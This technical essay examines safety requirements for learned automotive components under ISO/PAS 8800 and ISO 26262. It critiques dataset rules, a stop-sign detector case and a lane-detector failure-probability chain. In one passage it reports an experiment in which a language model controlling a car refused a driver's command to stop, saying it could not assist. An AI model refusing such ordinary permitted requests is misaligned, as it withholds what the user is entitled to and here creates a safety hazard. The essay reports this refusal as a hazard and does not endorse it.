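The first example requires a test dataset of at least 2,200 real-world frames. Reviewers check it against the criteria and confirm that it traces to a requirement on the AI system. The second requires at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation, and is tested with equivalence classes. Datasets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 annotated images pass, and datasets of 9,000, 7,500 and 5,000 fail. A dataset of 11,000 images also fails if only 9,500 have annotations. The third allows at most 70 percent of a pedestrian to be hidden from view,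 and is tested at the boundary. A sample at 70.0 percent passes and one at 70.1 percent fails.

These checks are as finite and decidable as anything in the radar example, and a program could run most of them in seconds. Yet a reviewer who took Clause 6 literally would return some of the requirements for revision. The second joins two conditions, so a case with 11,000 images and 9,500 annotations satisfies one and violates the other, which atomicity is supposed to prevent. It is also unclear whether the 10,000 images are a total or a minimum for each dataset, and none of the listed cases tests 9,999 or 10,000. The third requires only that the dataset include samples up to the limit, but the tests reject every sample beyond it.

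The larger problem is the third question from the radar example, whether meeting the requirement makes the harm less likely. At 30 frames per second, 2,200 consecutive video frames last 73 seconds, and a dataset made of one such clip would satisfy the first requirement. Reviewers are supposed to ensure that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but the case study contains no calculation that connects the number with a risk. A child who steps out from between parked cars may be more than 70 percent hidden at first. If the dataset excludes such samples, the requirement may keep the annotations clean but leave out the cases in which early detection matters most.

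These example requirements share the weakness of the rule against recursive functions, but not all dataset requirements do. Abbaspour and colleagues also discuss independence, a dataset property in ISO/PAS 8800 that requires developers to prevent information from leaking between training and test data. Researchers who examined two widely used driving datasets found that the same places appeared in both the training and test data. When they split the data geographically, the measured performance of mapping systems dropped significantly. A requirement that no location appear in both sets is as easy to check as a count of images, and it directly affects whether a test result holds on roads the component has never seen.

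A requirement on data constrains what a learned component is trained or tested on, but even a perfect dataset would not determine how the component behaves. Developers also need a requirement on its behaviour, and neither requirement can replace the other.

### Questions the specification leaves open

ISO 26262 ties its methods to the ASIL. According to *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, ISO/PAS 8800 has no equivalent and does not define how an AI system should comply with an ASIL. Two CARIAD specialists propose adding three development phases, for data preparation, model training and deployment, and defining properties such as robustness and interpretability for the results of each. They also give each test method a value for its rigour, an idea borrowed from IEC 61508, and assign a higher ASIL to more effective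 methods.

Development teams at Volkswagen already use the scheme, and one developer says it revealed gaps in the data for a model. It restores the old tables' rule that higher risk demands more rigour. It also depends on knowing how effective each method is, and CARIAD publishes no measurements of that. The old tables weren't based on measured failure rates either, but they relied on methods such as inspection and branch coverage, which had decades of use in ordinary software, a record that test methods for neural networks don't have yet.

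Language models are even harder to fit into the framework. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines proposals to let language models control vehicles. It points out that a carmaker that trains its own detector can trace the data and choose the tests, whereas one that buys a general-purpose model controls neither the data nor the training. Much of what Clause 11 demands is then outside the carmaker's control.

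They also ran an experiment with Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's speech, passes it to a language model and turns the answer into a command for the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models. The fastest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to command. A car at 50 km/h travels about 25 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds. When a driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers stress that 30 commands are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, but a single refusal to stop is enough to establish the hazard.

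A requirement can capture the delay more easily than the refusal. "Issue the command within 200 ms" would be an ordinary software requirement, and every model in the experiment would have failed it on average. The refusal falls under what ISO/PAS 8800 calls value alignment, which means that the system's behaviour should match human values and the expected human intent. Feakins and colleagues find only a few short passages on this property, with suggestions such as adversarial testing and an ethical framework. A tester can't pass or fail a car on "human values", so developers would have to break the property down into requirements such as "carry out every command to stop". They would then have to decide what the car should do when a driver gives that command in the fast lane of a motorway, where stopping could be dangerous.

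### The revisions under way

ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised" and is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. The American testing company UL said in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would tailor Part 6 to machine learning, add guidelines for training data and align with ISO/PAS 8800. UL did not expect publication before 2027.

Part 8, which contains the criteria for safety requirements, was a second working draft in March 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. A later ISO entry lists a twelve-week ballot on the draft international standard, starting on 14 October 2026, which would run into January 2027. At least 75 percent of the national bodies that vote must approve the draft, and a final draft then goes to a confirmation vote (ISO, 2026). DIN's *Road vehicles* entry shows that work on Part 6 started on 21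 October 2024 and had reached a working draft, though it may have advanced since.

The cross-industry guidance is changing too. Mickle and Nelson expect a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to replace TR 5469.

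## A stop-sign detector specified under ISO/PAS 8800

In January 2025 BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 by Hawkins (2025). *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* follows a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car from the vehicle's safety analysis to the tests of a trained network. Hawkins works on safety cases at the University of York, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* to explain York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. The two texts word some requirements differently, and comparing them helps to establish what the writers meant.

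The car's camera sends frames to a pre-processing step, which evens out the light, removes noise and can reject an unusable image. The detector, a learned component, then draws a box around each traffic sign and labels the sign's type. A database combines the results from successive frames with information from other sensors, and a decision component uses the combined data to decide when to brake.

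### From missed signs to frames

A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed. Under ISO 26262, engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. From this and the number of stop signs a car encounters in that distance, they calculate an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The detector sees each sign in many frames, so they also work out how many correct detections the decision component needs, and how far from the sign the car must start braking. Two other hazards lead to two more requirements.

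| Requirement | Content | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 metres | The car drives past a stop sign |
| SR2 | Keep false detections on the planned path below a limit per frame | The car stops without cause and another hits it from behind |
| SR3 | Detect stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position | The car obeys a sign meant for other traffic |

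ISO 26262 prescribes this kind of chain, but Hawkins gives none of the figures behind the 95 percent or the 80 metres, such as the acceptable number of misses or the car's top speed, so a reviewer can't recalculate either. The distance is at least plausible, since a car travelling at about 79 km/h can stop within 80 metres if it reacts at once and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared.

The wording of SR1 is a bigger problem, because it doesn't make clear whether the 95 percent applies to all frames together or to each sign separately. Suppose a test drive passes 100 stop signs and the camera takes 40 frames of each, 4,000 in all. A detector that misses five of the signs in all 40 of their frames and finds the other 95 in all of theirs is right in 3,800 frames, which is exactly 95 percent. It meets SR1 on the first reading, even though it never detects five of the signs. On the second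 reading, it has to find each sign in at least 38 of 40 frames, so it fails for those five. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues write "any stop sign" where the BSI text has "stop signs", which is closer to the second reading but still ambiguous.

The same drafting error could occur in a requirement for a programmed component. "95 percent of radar messages shall arrive on time" would allow the radar to stop sending messages for a twentieth of the journey. Adding "for each stop sign" corrects the error in SR1.

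The choice between the two readings would matter less if misses were independent. With a 5 percent chance of a miss in each frame, the detector would miss five given frames in a row about once in 3 million times. But successive frames show the same sign in the same light. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, combine a network's classifications of a traffic sign over several frames and warn that errors usually depend on one another. In a competition that Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe in *Man vs. Computer*, for example, the winning group of neural networks recognised 99.46 percent of the images of German traffic signs, yet one overexposed sign caused more than 15 percent of its errors. Rewording the requirement can't remove this dependence, so developers have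 to measure it on the trained network before they can convert an acceptable number of missed signs into a percentage of frames.

### Two readings of the limit on false detections

Under SR2, when no stop sign exists on the planned path, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the probability of not reporting a sign must exceed 99 percent, so that the component reports a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames. It could also mean that the probability of a false report must not exceed 99 percent, which would allow a detector that reports a non-existent sign in 98 percent of frames. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues intend the first meaning, since they set the limit at "less than 1% in each frame". A programmer writing conventional software would need the requirement clarified just as a neural network developer would.

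Even the intended limit of 1 percent relies on the rest of the car to filter out errors. At 25 frames per second, it allows a false detection every four seconds on average, so the decision component has to ignore isolated reports. If it waited for three in a row and the errors were independent, a false alarm would occur about once in 11 hours. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign stays in view for several seconds and can easily produce three false reports in a row.

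SR3 has the opposite problem because it contains no percentage. If SR3 is taken literally, a single detection 1.3 metres from the true position violates it, whereas SR1 tolerates errors in 5 percent of frames.

### How mean average precision works

Developers of object detectors seldom measure errors in metres or in missed signs per mile. Hawkins therefore translates SR1 through SR3 into MLR1, which requires the network to detect stop signs with a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

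The calculation starts with the boxes. Someone has marked the true position of each sign in the test images with a box, and the detector draws its own. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

$$IoU(A,B) = \frac{area(A \cap B)}{area(A \cup B)}$$

If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the detector's box is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A detection counts as correct if the IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

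The detector also attaches a confidence score to each report. As *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) explains, the tester sorts the reports from most to least confident and recalculates precision and recall after each one. Suppose the images contain five stop signs and the detector makes six reports.

| Report | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
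|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | yes | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | no | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 | no | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The tester first smooths out dips in the curve by giving each level of recall the best precision the detector reaches at that level or any higher one. Here precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.60, then 0.80 up to a recall of 0.80. The detector never finds the fifth sign, so precision counts as zero above a recall of 0.80. The average precision is 0.60 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.76.

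The "mean" usually refers to an average over several types of object, but MLR1 covers only stop signs. It can also refer to an average over several IoU thresholds. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) notes that one common benchmark, PASCAL VOC, uses a single threshold of 0.5, while another, MSCOCO, averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A detector that finds every sign without a false report, but always with the 20-pixel error above, would score 1.00 by the PASCAL VOC method and 0.40 by the MSCOCO method, because an IoU of 0.67 passes only four of MSCOCO's ten thresholds. MLR1 doesn't specify the method, so the same detector could pass in one laboratory and fail in another. Adding a clause that specifies the method would fix this too.

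### Whether 0.90 is enough

Hawkins states that developers must separately justify that the 0.90 threshold satisfies SR1 to SR3, but doesn't supply the justification. No justification is possible for SR1. A detector that finds the stop sign in 90 percent of frames and never makes a false report has an average precision of exactly 0.90, so it passes MLR1, but it misses twice as many frames as SR1 allows.

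MLR1 doesn't guarantee SR2 either, because false reports don't lower average precision if they have less confidence than every correct report. A detector could find every sign with a confidence above 0.8, report a phantom sign in every empty frame with a confidence of 0.6, and still have an average precision of 1.00. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, the car would keep every real sign and discard every phantom, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would accept the phantoms too. Oksuz and colleagues point out that average precision doesn't indicate which threshold to use. They also construct three very different detectors that all score 0.5. One finds half of the objects without a false report, and another finds all of them but reports each one twice.

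For SR3, the tester has to convert overlap in an image into metres on the road. Sideways errors cause little trouble, because an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a shift of only 25 centimetres for a sign 75 centimetres wide. Distance errors are a bigger problem if the car estimates distance from the size of the box. A well-centred box with an IoU of 0.90 then makes a sign at 80 metres appear about 4 metres further away, and keeping the error within 1.2 metres would require an IoU of about 0.97. A map or another sensor could supply the distance instead, but then MLR1 has little to do with whether the car meets SR3.

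Hawkins suggests calculating distances from the images to show that an IoU that violates the mean average precision requirement also violates SR3. That would show that MLR1 is no stricter than necessary, but a safety case needs to show the converse, that whatever violates SR3 also violates MLR1. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues make the same mistake, which is not specific to machine learning. In the fuel gauge example, showing that every voltage outside the limits is wrong would not rule out wrong voltages within them.

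Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, prove a link of the kind that is missing here. They assume that the IoU between a detector's box and the real one is always at least α, and ask how much a car must enlarge the detector's box to be sure of covering the object. In the worst case, the detector's box lies inside the real one, shares an edge with it and has only a fraction α of its width *l*. Half its width, α*l*/2, must then grow by the missing (1 − α)*l*, so the enlargement factor is

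$$k = \frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5 the car has to triple the width and height of the box, and with α = 0.9 it has to enlarge them by 22 percent. The proof requires every box to meet a minimum, which an average such as MLR1 can't guarantee. The proof also doesn't cover signs that the detector misses altogether.

MLR1 also drops SR1's restriction to signs on the planned path within 80 metres. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety metric for perception, shows why such a restriction matters with an example in which a car approaching a junction fails to detect the one vehicle that is going to hit it. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the car detects the other objects well. The proposed safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as that vehicle gets closer.

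Hawkins describes the 0.90 limit as an acceptable trade-off between the three measures, but SR1 to SR3 set separate limits, and a low rate of false alarms doesn't compensate for a missed sign. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues write that a single value can rarely define a performance threshold for safety. They suggest validating such requirements through expert review or by simulating a car whose detector meets them. A simulation would have to cover many detectors that score 0.90, because they can fail in very different ways.

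It would be simpler to test SR1 and SR2 directly, by counting missed and false detections in frames labelled with the distance to each sign. The York paper proposes choosing between candidate networks by comparing them on SR1 and SR2. Developers can still use mean average precision to monitor training, but they don't have to make it the acceptance criterion just because the component is learned.

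### 1,728 combinations of conditions

MLR2 requires the network to satisfy MLR1 over a range of conditions.

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

These levels allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins calls the list simplified, and it leaves "medium" rain and "severe" damage undefined. It's also unclear whether the network must score 0.90 in each combination or on average over all of them. If only the average matters, the network could pass while failing completely in fog. If it must score 0.90 in each combination, it must do so even for a severely damaged, half-hidden sign in the dark, in heavy rain and dense fog, and the requirement probably fails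 the feasibility criterion.

Five requirements on the data follow from MLR1 and MLR2.

| Requirement | Content | How Hawkins checks it |
|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Images are "sufficiently representative" of the car's camera | The cameras are comparable and the resolution is identical |
| DR2 | All road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | Developers remove signs that don't apply in the UK |
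| DR3 | Each box contains the whole sign, including hidden parts | Trained staff draw the boxes and someone checks a random sample |
| DR4 | Every sign in the UK regulations has equally many samples | Developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5 | The data include each viable combination of the conditions above | Developers count the conditions in the data and add synthetic images |

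DR3 is a good requirement because two reviewers could apply it to the same image and agree. DR1 sets no criterion for "sufficiently". The check on DR4 changes the requirement instead of meeting it, because merging several wildlife signs into one class doesn't produce equal numbers of each sign.

The dataset is too small to meet DR5. It has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, an average of about 1,209 per class. Even if every image in a class of that size showed a different combination, about 30 percent of the combinations would be missing.

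A lot therefore depends on which combinations count as "viable". Some can be excluded, since glare from a low sun is unlikely in dense fog. If half were excluded, 864 would remain, and an average class would have 1.4 images for each, hardly enough to measure anything. Hawkins doesn't list the viable combinations, so a developer who can't find images of one can declare it not viable. An agreed list would close this loophole, which requirements on programmed software can also contain.

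The number of combinations is harder to deal with. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) proposes covering every combination of levels for any *k* conditions, instead of for all the conditions together. The conditions in MLR2 have 183 pairs of levels (*k* = 2) and 847 triples (*k* = 3). A single image covers 15 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images could cover them all. But a dataset that covers every pair may still leave out a half-hidden sign in fog and low light, a combination of three conditions that Hawkins's domain experts single out as difficult. Nobody can tell by inspecting a neural network which conditions affect one another, so its developers have little reason to trust that covering pairs is enough.

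Developers could satisfy DR5 by filling all the gaps with synthetic images. Hawkins's example uses simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, with staff checking a random sample of the AI's images. Groß and colleagues turned 11,760 images of traffic signs into 329,280 by applying 28 realistic settings, based on historical weather data and street locations, to each series of images. A program could also produce all 1,728 combinations for every sign. But this wouldn't add any new signs or junctions, and a network that copes with artificial rain may not cope with real rain. If developers use the same program to make the training and test images, the test can't show that the rain is unrealistic.

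### German images for British roads

Hawkins doesn't name the dataset, but its size, country and number of classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Stallkamp and colleagues compiled that benchmark's 51,840 images from about ten hours of daytime video. They kept 30 images of each physical sign, which makes about 40 different signs per class. The weather hardly changes while a car passes a sign, so if this is the dataset, an average class contains about 40 real situations, all in daytime, compared with 1,728 combinations. Groß and colleagues add that the benchmark has no information on the weather, so developers would have to label the conditions before counting them.

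The benchmark is also a poor match for a detector. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which publishes the data, each image contains a single sign with a narrow border around it. The detector has to find signs in a whole street scene, and SR2 concerns frames that contain no stop sign on the planned path. *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, a separate dataset from the institute, contains whole scenes, but only 900 of them.

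Hawkins sets aside 20 percent of the images in each class for internal testing. Stallkamp and colleagues kept all images of each physical sign in one subset so that the subsets would be independent, but Hawkins mentions no such rule.

Stop signs are red octagons in both countries, so German examples are useful for a British car, but the signs' surroundings differ more. British cars drive on the left, which puts most signs on the other side of the picture, and the shopfronts and advertising boards that might cause false detections are different too. Removing German signs satisfies DR2 but doesn't supply the British signs that DR4 requires. This problem arises because a network learns its behaviour from examples, so it matters where they come from, whereas the radar software's limit of 100 milliseconds works the same way in both countries.

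### The fog test

People who took no part in developing the network create a separate dataset for verification. They add images of each condition at its extremes and of combinations of conditions that human drivers find difficult, and use synthetic images where they can't get real ones. Hawkins pays particular attention to fog, which is difficult for the car's camera.

The fog test uses DeepCert, a tool that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) present in *DeepCert*. It adds haze to an image by mixing each pixel *x* with the colour of the haze, *C*:

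$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C$$

At a haze level of ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a solid block of colour. DeepCert first tries ε = 0.5, then repeatedly halves the interval to find the level at which the network starts to get the image wrong. According to Hawkins, the selected network keeps the required score of 0.90 up to ε = 0.5.

That result doesn't show whether the network satisfies MLR2, because nobody has defined how much haze counts as "high" fog. At 0.5, the formula halves the contrast between any two pixels, but it doesn't give the visibility in metres. It also applies the same haze to the whole image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

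The origin of the result is also doubtful. Hawkins calls the network "Model 3b", but in the DeepCert paper Model 3B sorts small images of speed-limit signs into seven classes. It doesn't detect stop signs or draw boxes, and the paper reports its accuracy, not its mean average precision. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues call their own version of the fog plot an "illustrative example". The result is best read as a sample of the evidence a developer should produce, not as evidence about a real stop-sign detector.

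Finding the level at which a network fails also doesn't prove that it works at every lower level. On one image of an everyday object, DeepCert's search found the first error at a haze level of 0.365. A formal proof tool then found an error at 0.072, after which the network recovered before failing again. Unlike the radar code, which has a single threshold, a network can switch between right and wrong answers as the haze thickens. The DeepCert team ran the formal tool only on small networks, with 30 images for each. According to the York paper, such methods can't yet handle networks as large as those used in many industrial applications.

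Hawkins also wants to show that the detector is no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. This criterion would be sensible if someone had measured how well drivers do it. Hawkins gives no such measurement, although Stallkamp and colleagues had measured people's accuracy on cropped traffic signs in 2012. Without a figure for drivers in fog, we can't tell whether a haze level of 0.5 meets the criterion.

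### The case for the method

Despite these faults, the method gives an assessor a lot of evidence to examine. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a pass/fail criterion for every test case. The data requirements trace to MLR1 and MLR2, then to SR1–SR3, and finally to hazards on the road. Developers also log why they chose a particular network and training technique. The requirements are precise enough to criticise, since a short calculation shows that an average precision of 0.90 doesn't guarantee detection in 95 percent of frames. Hawkins presents the example as a single pass through a process that developers should repeat many times, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished safety case.

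Developers could correct most of the wording in an afternoon by applying SR1 to each sign, replacing SR2 with the York version, specifying the IoU threshold and listing the viable combinations. They would still need more data to find out how misses cluster, whether artificial rain resembles real rain and whether German streets are close enough to British ones. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues include among their open questions how to define precise metrics and how to justify data properties from a safety perspective.

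If a component meets its requirements in only part of the input space, ISO/PAS 8800 requires its developers to report this to the engineers responsible for the vehicle. A detector that works up to a haze level of 0.5 might then be acceptable in a car that slows down, relies on another sensor or does not drive itself in thicker fog. Such a car would need a reliable way to measure the fog, which would need its own safety requirement.

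## A lane detector and a target of one failure in 100 million hours

Hawkins's stop-sign example left out the figures that connect a missed sign with an acceptable risk. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives such figures for another learned component, a network that finds lane markings in camera images. The figures run from a failure probability per hour of driving to the network's accuracy in single frames, and a reader can recalculate much of the chain.

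The network is part of a function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 metres per second (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide. The network passes the markings it detects to a lane tracker, which estimates how far the car is from the middle of the lane, and a controller steers accordingly. When the network detects no markings, the tracker extrapolates from earlier ones.

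### From the lane to the frame

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The lateral error does not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate for more than 0.94 seconds |
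| Network | Accuracy is at least 0.889 |
| Network | Recall is above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
| Network | The mean squared error of correct detections is below 0.66 metres |

A probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour is one failure in 100 million hours on average. The limit of 0.66 metres is plausible, because a centred car has 0.95 metres on each side and would still be 0.29 metres from the line at that limit. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivation of that limit and of the 143 frames to a later paper.

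Counting frames instead of seconds is a mistake that a reviewer could catch in any requirement. Elsewhere the paper equates 0.94 seconds with 94 frames, so the camera must take 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres. If a supplier fitted a camera that takes 30 frames per second, the same 143 frames would last 4.8 seconds, and the car would travel 148 metres using a wrong estimate of the lane's position.

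### A template with a field for failure probability

Engineers often write requirements from templates, which fix the parts of a sentence so that nobody forgets one. A requirement written in the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) might say that this network outputs the detected lane positions to the tracker whenever markings are visible. A network that places every line a metre too far to the left would satisfy that requirement. The York template is based on FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured sentences into formal logic. FRET's own template suits deterministic components, so Shahbeigi and colleagues add fields for what a learned component needs.

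| Field | Example for the lane detector | What a tester couldn't decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Dry motorway in daylight | Where the requirement applies |
| Condition | The lane has visible markings | Which frames count |
| Metric | Lateral error | What to measure |
| Relation and threshold | At most 0.66 metres | Which measurements are too large |
| Number of inputs | 143 consecutive frames | Whether one bad frame is a failure |
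| Probability of failure | Below a stated rate per hour | How many failures are too many |
| Confidence | At least 90 percent | Depends on what "confidence" means |

An engineer could write most of this into an EARS sentence, because EARS fixes the order of the clauses but hardly restricts their content. The advantage of the York template is that a reviewer notices an empty field. The fields are also useful for components that are not learned. For example, a requirement on a radar that sometimes loses messages would benefit from a number of inputs and a failure probability.

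The last field needs more work. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as the share of time the condition must hold and as the uncertainty about the requirement, and they leave the details to future work. In the first sense, a value of 90 percent would allow the car to violate its limit for six minutes in every hour. In the second, testers would use it to decide how much evidence to collect.

The context field uses what the paper calls partial operational domains, subsets of the ODD such as "motorway, sun" or "motorway, rain". Engineers start with one, attach the performance requirements to it, and add others until the set covers everything that could affect the network. They may leave out an attribute such as air temperature if they document why it doesn't matter. This records conditions more tidily than the stop-sign example's undefined list of "viable" combinations, but someone still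 has to decide which attributes matter before the network's weaknesses are known.

### How often a frame may be wrong

A long run of wrong frames is rare but endangers the car. The central calculation relates the probability of such a run to the error rate in a single frame, which testers can measure. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability of 143 wrong frames in a row to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The single-frame error rate this allows depends almost entirely on how errors in successive frames are related.

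If the errors are independent, the probability of 143 in a row is *P*¹⁴³, where *P* is the per-frame error rate. This is below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ as long as *P* is below 0.86. A network that got 86 percent of its frames wrong would then be good enough, which strongly suggests that the errors are not independent. At the other extreme, the first error guarantees all the rest, for example because the sun shines straight into the lens. The probability of the whole run is then *P*, so *P* itself must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

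Shahbeigi and colleagues choose something in between. They assume that the chance of an error grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame and arrive at a limit of 0.027. This formula reproduces their result:

$$P \times 1.05P \times 1.05^2P \times \dots \times 1.05^{142}P = 1.05^{10153}\,P^{143} < 6\times10^{-10}$$

With *P* = 0.027, the factors exceed 1 from the 76th frame on, so they are no longer probabilities. The last one is about 28. Capping each factor at 1 raises the limit to about 0.243.

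| Assumption about successive errors | Highest acceptable error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.86 |
| Chance grows by 5 percent per frame, capped at 1 | 0.243 |
| Chance grows by 5 percent per frame, as in the paper | 0.027 |
| The first error guarantees the rest | 0.0000000006 |

The required accuracy of 0.889 allows an error rate of 0.111, about four times the paper's own limit of 0.027. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the stricter figure against safeguards elsewhere in the car and the results of offline validation. The first reason is legitimate, but they don't state how much each safeguard contributes, and a safeguard used to justify relaxing a safety requirement needs its own requirement. The second reason is worrying. If developers lower a threshold because of how the network performed, passing it is weaker evidence that the hazard is controlled.

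With the factors capped, an error rate of 0.111 meets the budget, so the chosen accuracy is easier to defend than the paper suggests. This result assumes a growth factor of 1.05. The error rate would still meet the budget at a factor of 1.12, but not at 1.13. The traceability of the whole chain therefore depends on the growth factor, for which the paper reports no measurement.

A simpler model shows that even short bursts of errors can break the chain. Suppose that 11.1 percent of frames are wrong overall, and that after any wrong frame the next is also wrong with probability *q*. The chance that 143 given frames are all wrong is 0.111 × *q*¹⁴², which stays below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ only if *q* is below about 0.87. At that limit, bursts of errors last 8 frames on average, which at 100 frames per second is 0.08 seconds, or 2.5 metres of road. Bridge shadows and most stretches of worn paint are longer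 than that, so they could cause longer bursts.

Burst length is a better basis for a requirement than accuracy alone because testers can measure it. A recording of 100 hours contains 36 million frames, enough to show whether bursts typically last 3 frames or 30. It can't show how often a burst reaches 143 frames if that happens once in a million hours, because the longest bursts may have causes that never occur in the recording. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a similar weakness in another calculation, which allowed a learned component to miss an object in up to 19 percent of images. That limit assumed a Poisson distribution, a standard model for independent events, and the paper finds the assumption poorly justified.

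The units of the budget also matter. If 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to each stretch of 143 frames, the car could fail with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, since an hour contains about 2,500 such stretches. That is 150 times the limit for the whole vehicle. If it applies to an hour of driving, the limit for independent errors falls from 0.86 to about 0.80. Adding "per hour" or "per 143 frames" to the requirement would make clear which is meant.

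Shahbeigi and colleagues treat systematic failures separately, because a blind spot in the training data can make the network fail every time it meets the same situation. They say developers must eliminate such failures and repeat the safety process after any reproducible failure in validation. This is similar to ISO 26262's strictness about known errors, but it is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 0.889. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same image, so every wrong frame in the test set is reproducible. The rule presumably concerns patterns of failure, such as losing the line at every motorway exit, and it would need to define when wrong frames count as a pattern.

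### Recall, precision and an error in metres

For missed markings, the paper allows fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection, which matches the 0.94 seconds for which the tracker may extrapolate. It converts this into a per-frame probability of at most 0.798, which is the figure for independent errors, since 0.798⁹⁴ is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The growth formula from the other calculation would give 0.083. The paper therefore treats the network's errors as independent here, although its other calculation assumes that one error makes further errors by the same network more likely.

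The 94 frames also include some where the road has no marking and the network correctly reports none. Even a perfect network would violate the requirement on any unmarked stretch longer than 29 metres. Training can't fix that, so this part of the requirement belongs in the ODD as a condition on the road.

Shahbeigi and colleagues explore combinations of errors and, from the limits of 0.798 and 0.027, obtain a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. The result fits a road where the network reports markings in only about a fifth of frames, the smallest share that the 0.798 limit allows. Errors are rare in absolute terms there because most frames contain no markings to miss. On an ordinary motorway, nearly every frame contains a marking, so a recall of 0.91 means the network misses it in about 9 percent of frames. That satisfies the accuracy requirement but is more than three times the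 0.027 limit that the recall figure is supposed to meet.

A precision of 0.995 allows one false report in 200, so the test is only useful if the people who label the images make fewer mistakes than that. Labels are often less reliable. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 percent of the time on average. Lane markings are easier to judge than web pages, but people can still disagree about worn paint and old lines at roadworks.

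The paper also distinguishes false reports by where they appear. A phantom line closer to the car than the real one can pull the estimated centre of the lane sideways, so it matters more than a phantom line further away. Both kinds lower precision equally, so a network could improve its precision by producing fewer of the less serious kind while the dangerous kind stayed as frequent as before.

The last requirement limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but the limit should be in square metres because the error is squared. A limit of 0.66 square metres would allow a typical error of √0.66, or about 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement allows. To keep the typical error at 0.66 metres, the limit would have to be about 0.44 square metres.

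The bigger problem is that an average can hide a dangerous run of errors, even with the correct unit. Suppose the network is exactly right over 2,000 frames, or 20 seconds of driving, except for 150 consecutive frames where it is 2 metres off. Its mean squared error is 150 × 4 / 2,000 = 0.3 square metres, so it passes easily. But the car's position error has exceeded half a lane for 1.5 seconds, which is the event the chain is meant to prevent. A requirement could limit the longest run of errors above 0.66 metres, which is just as easy to compute from the same frames.

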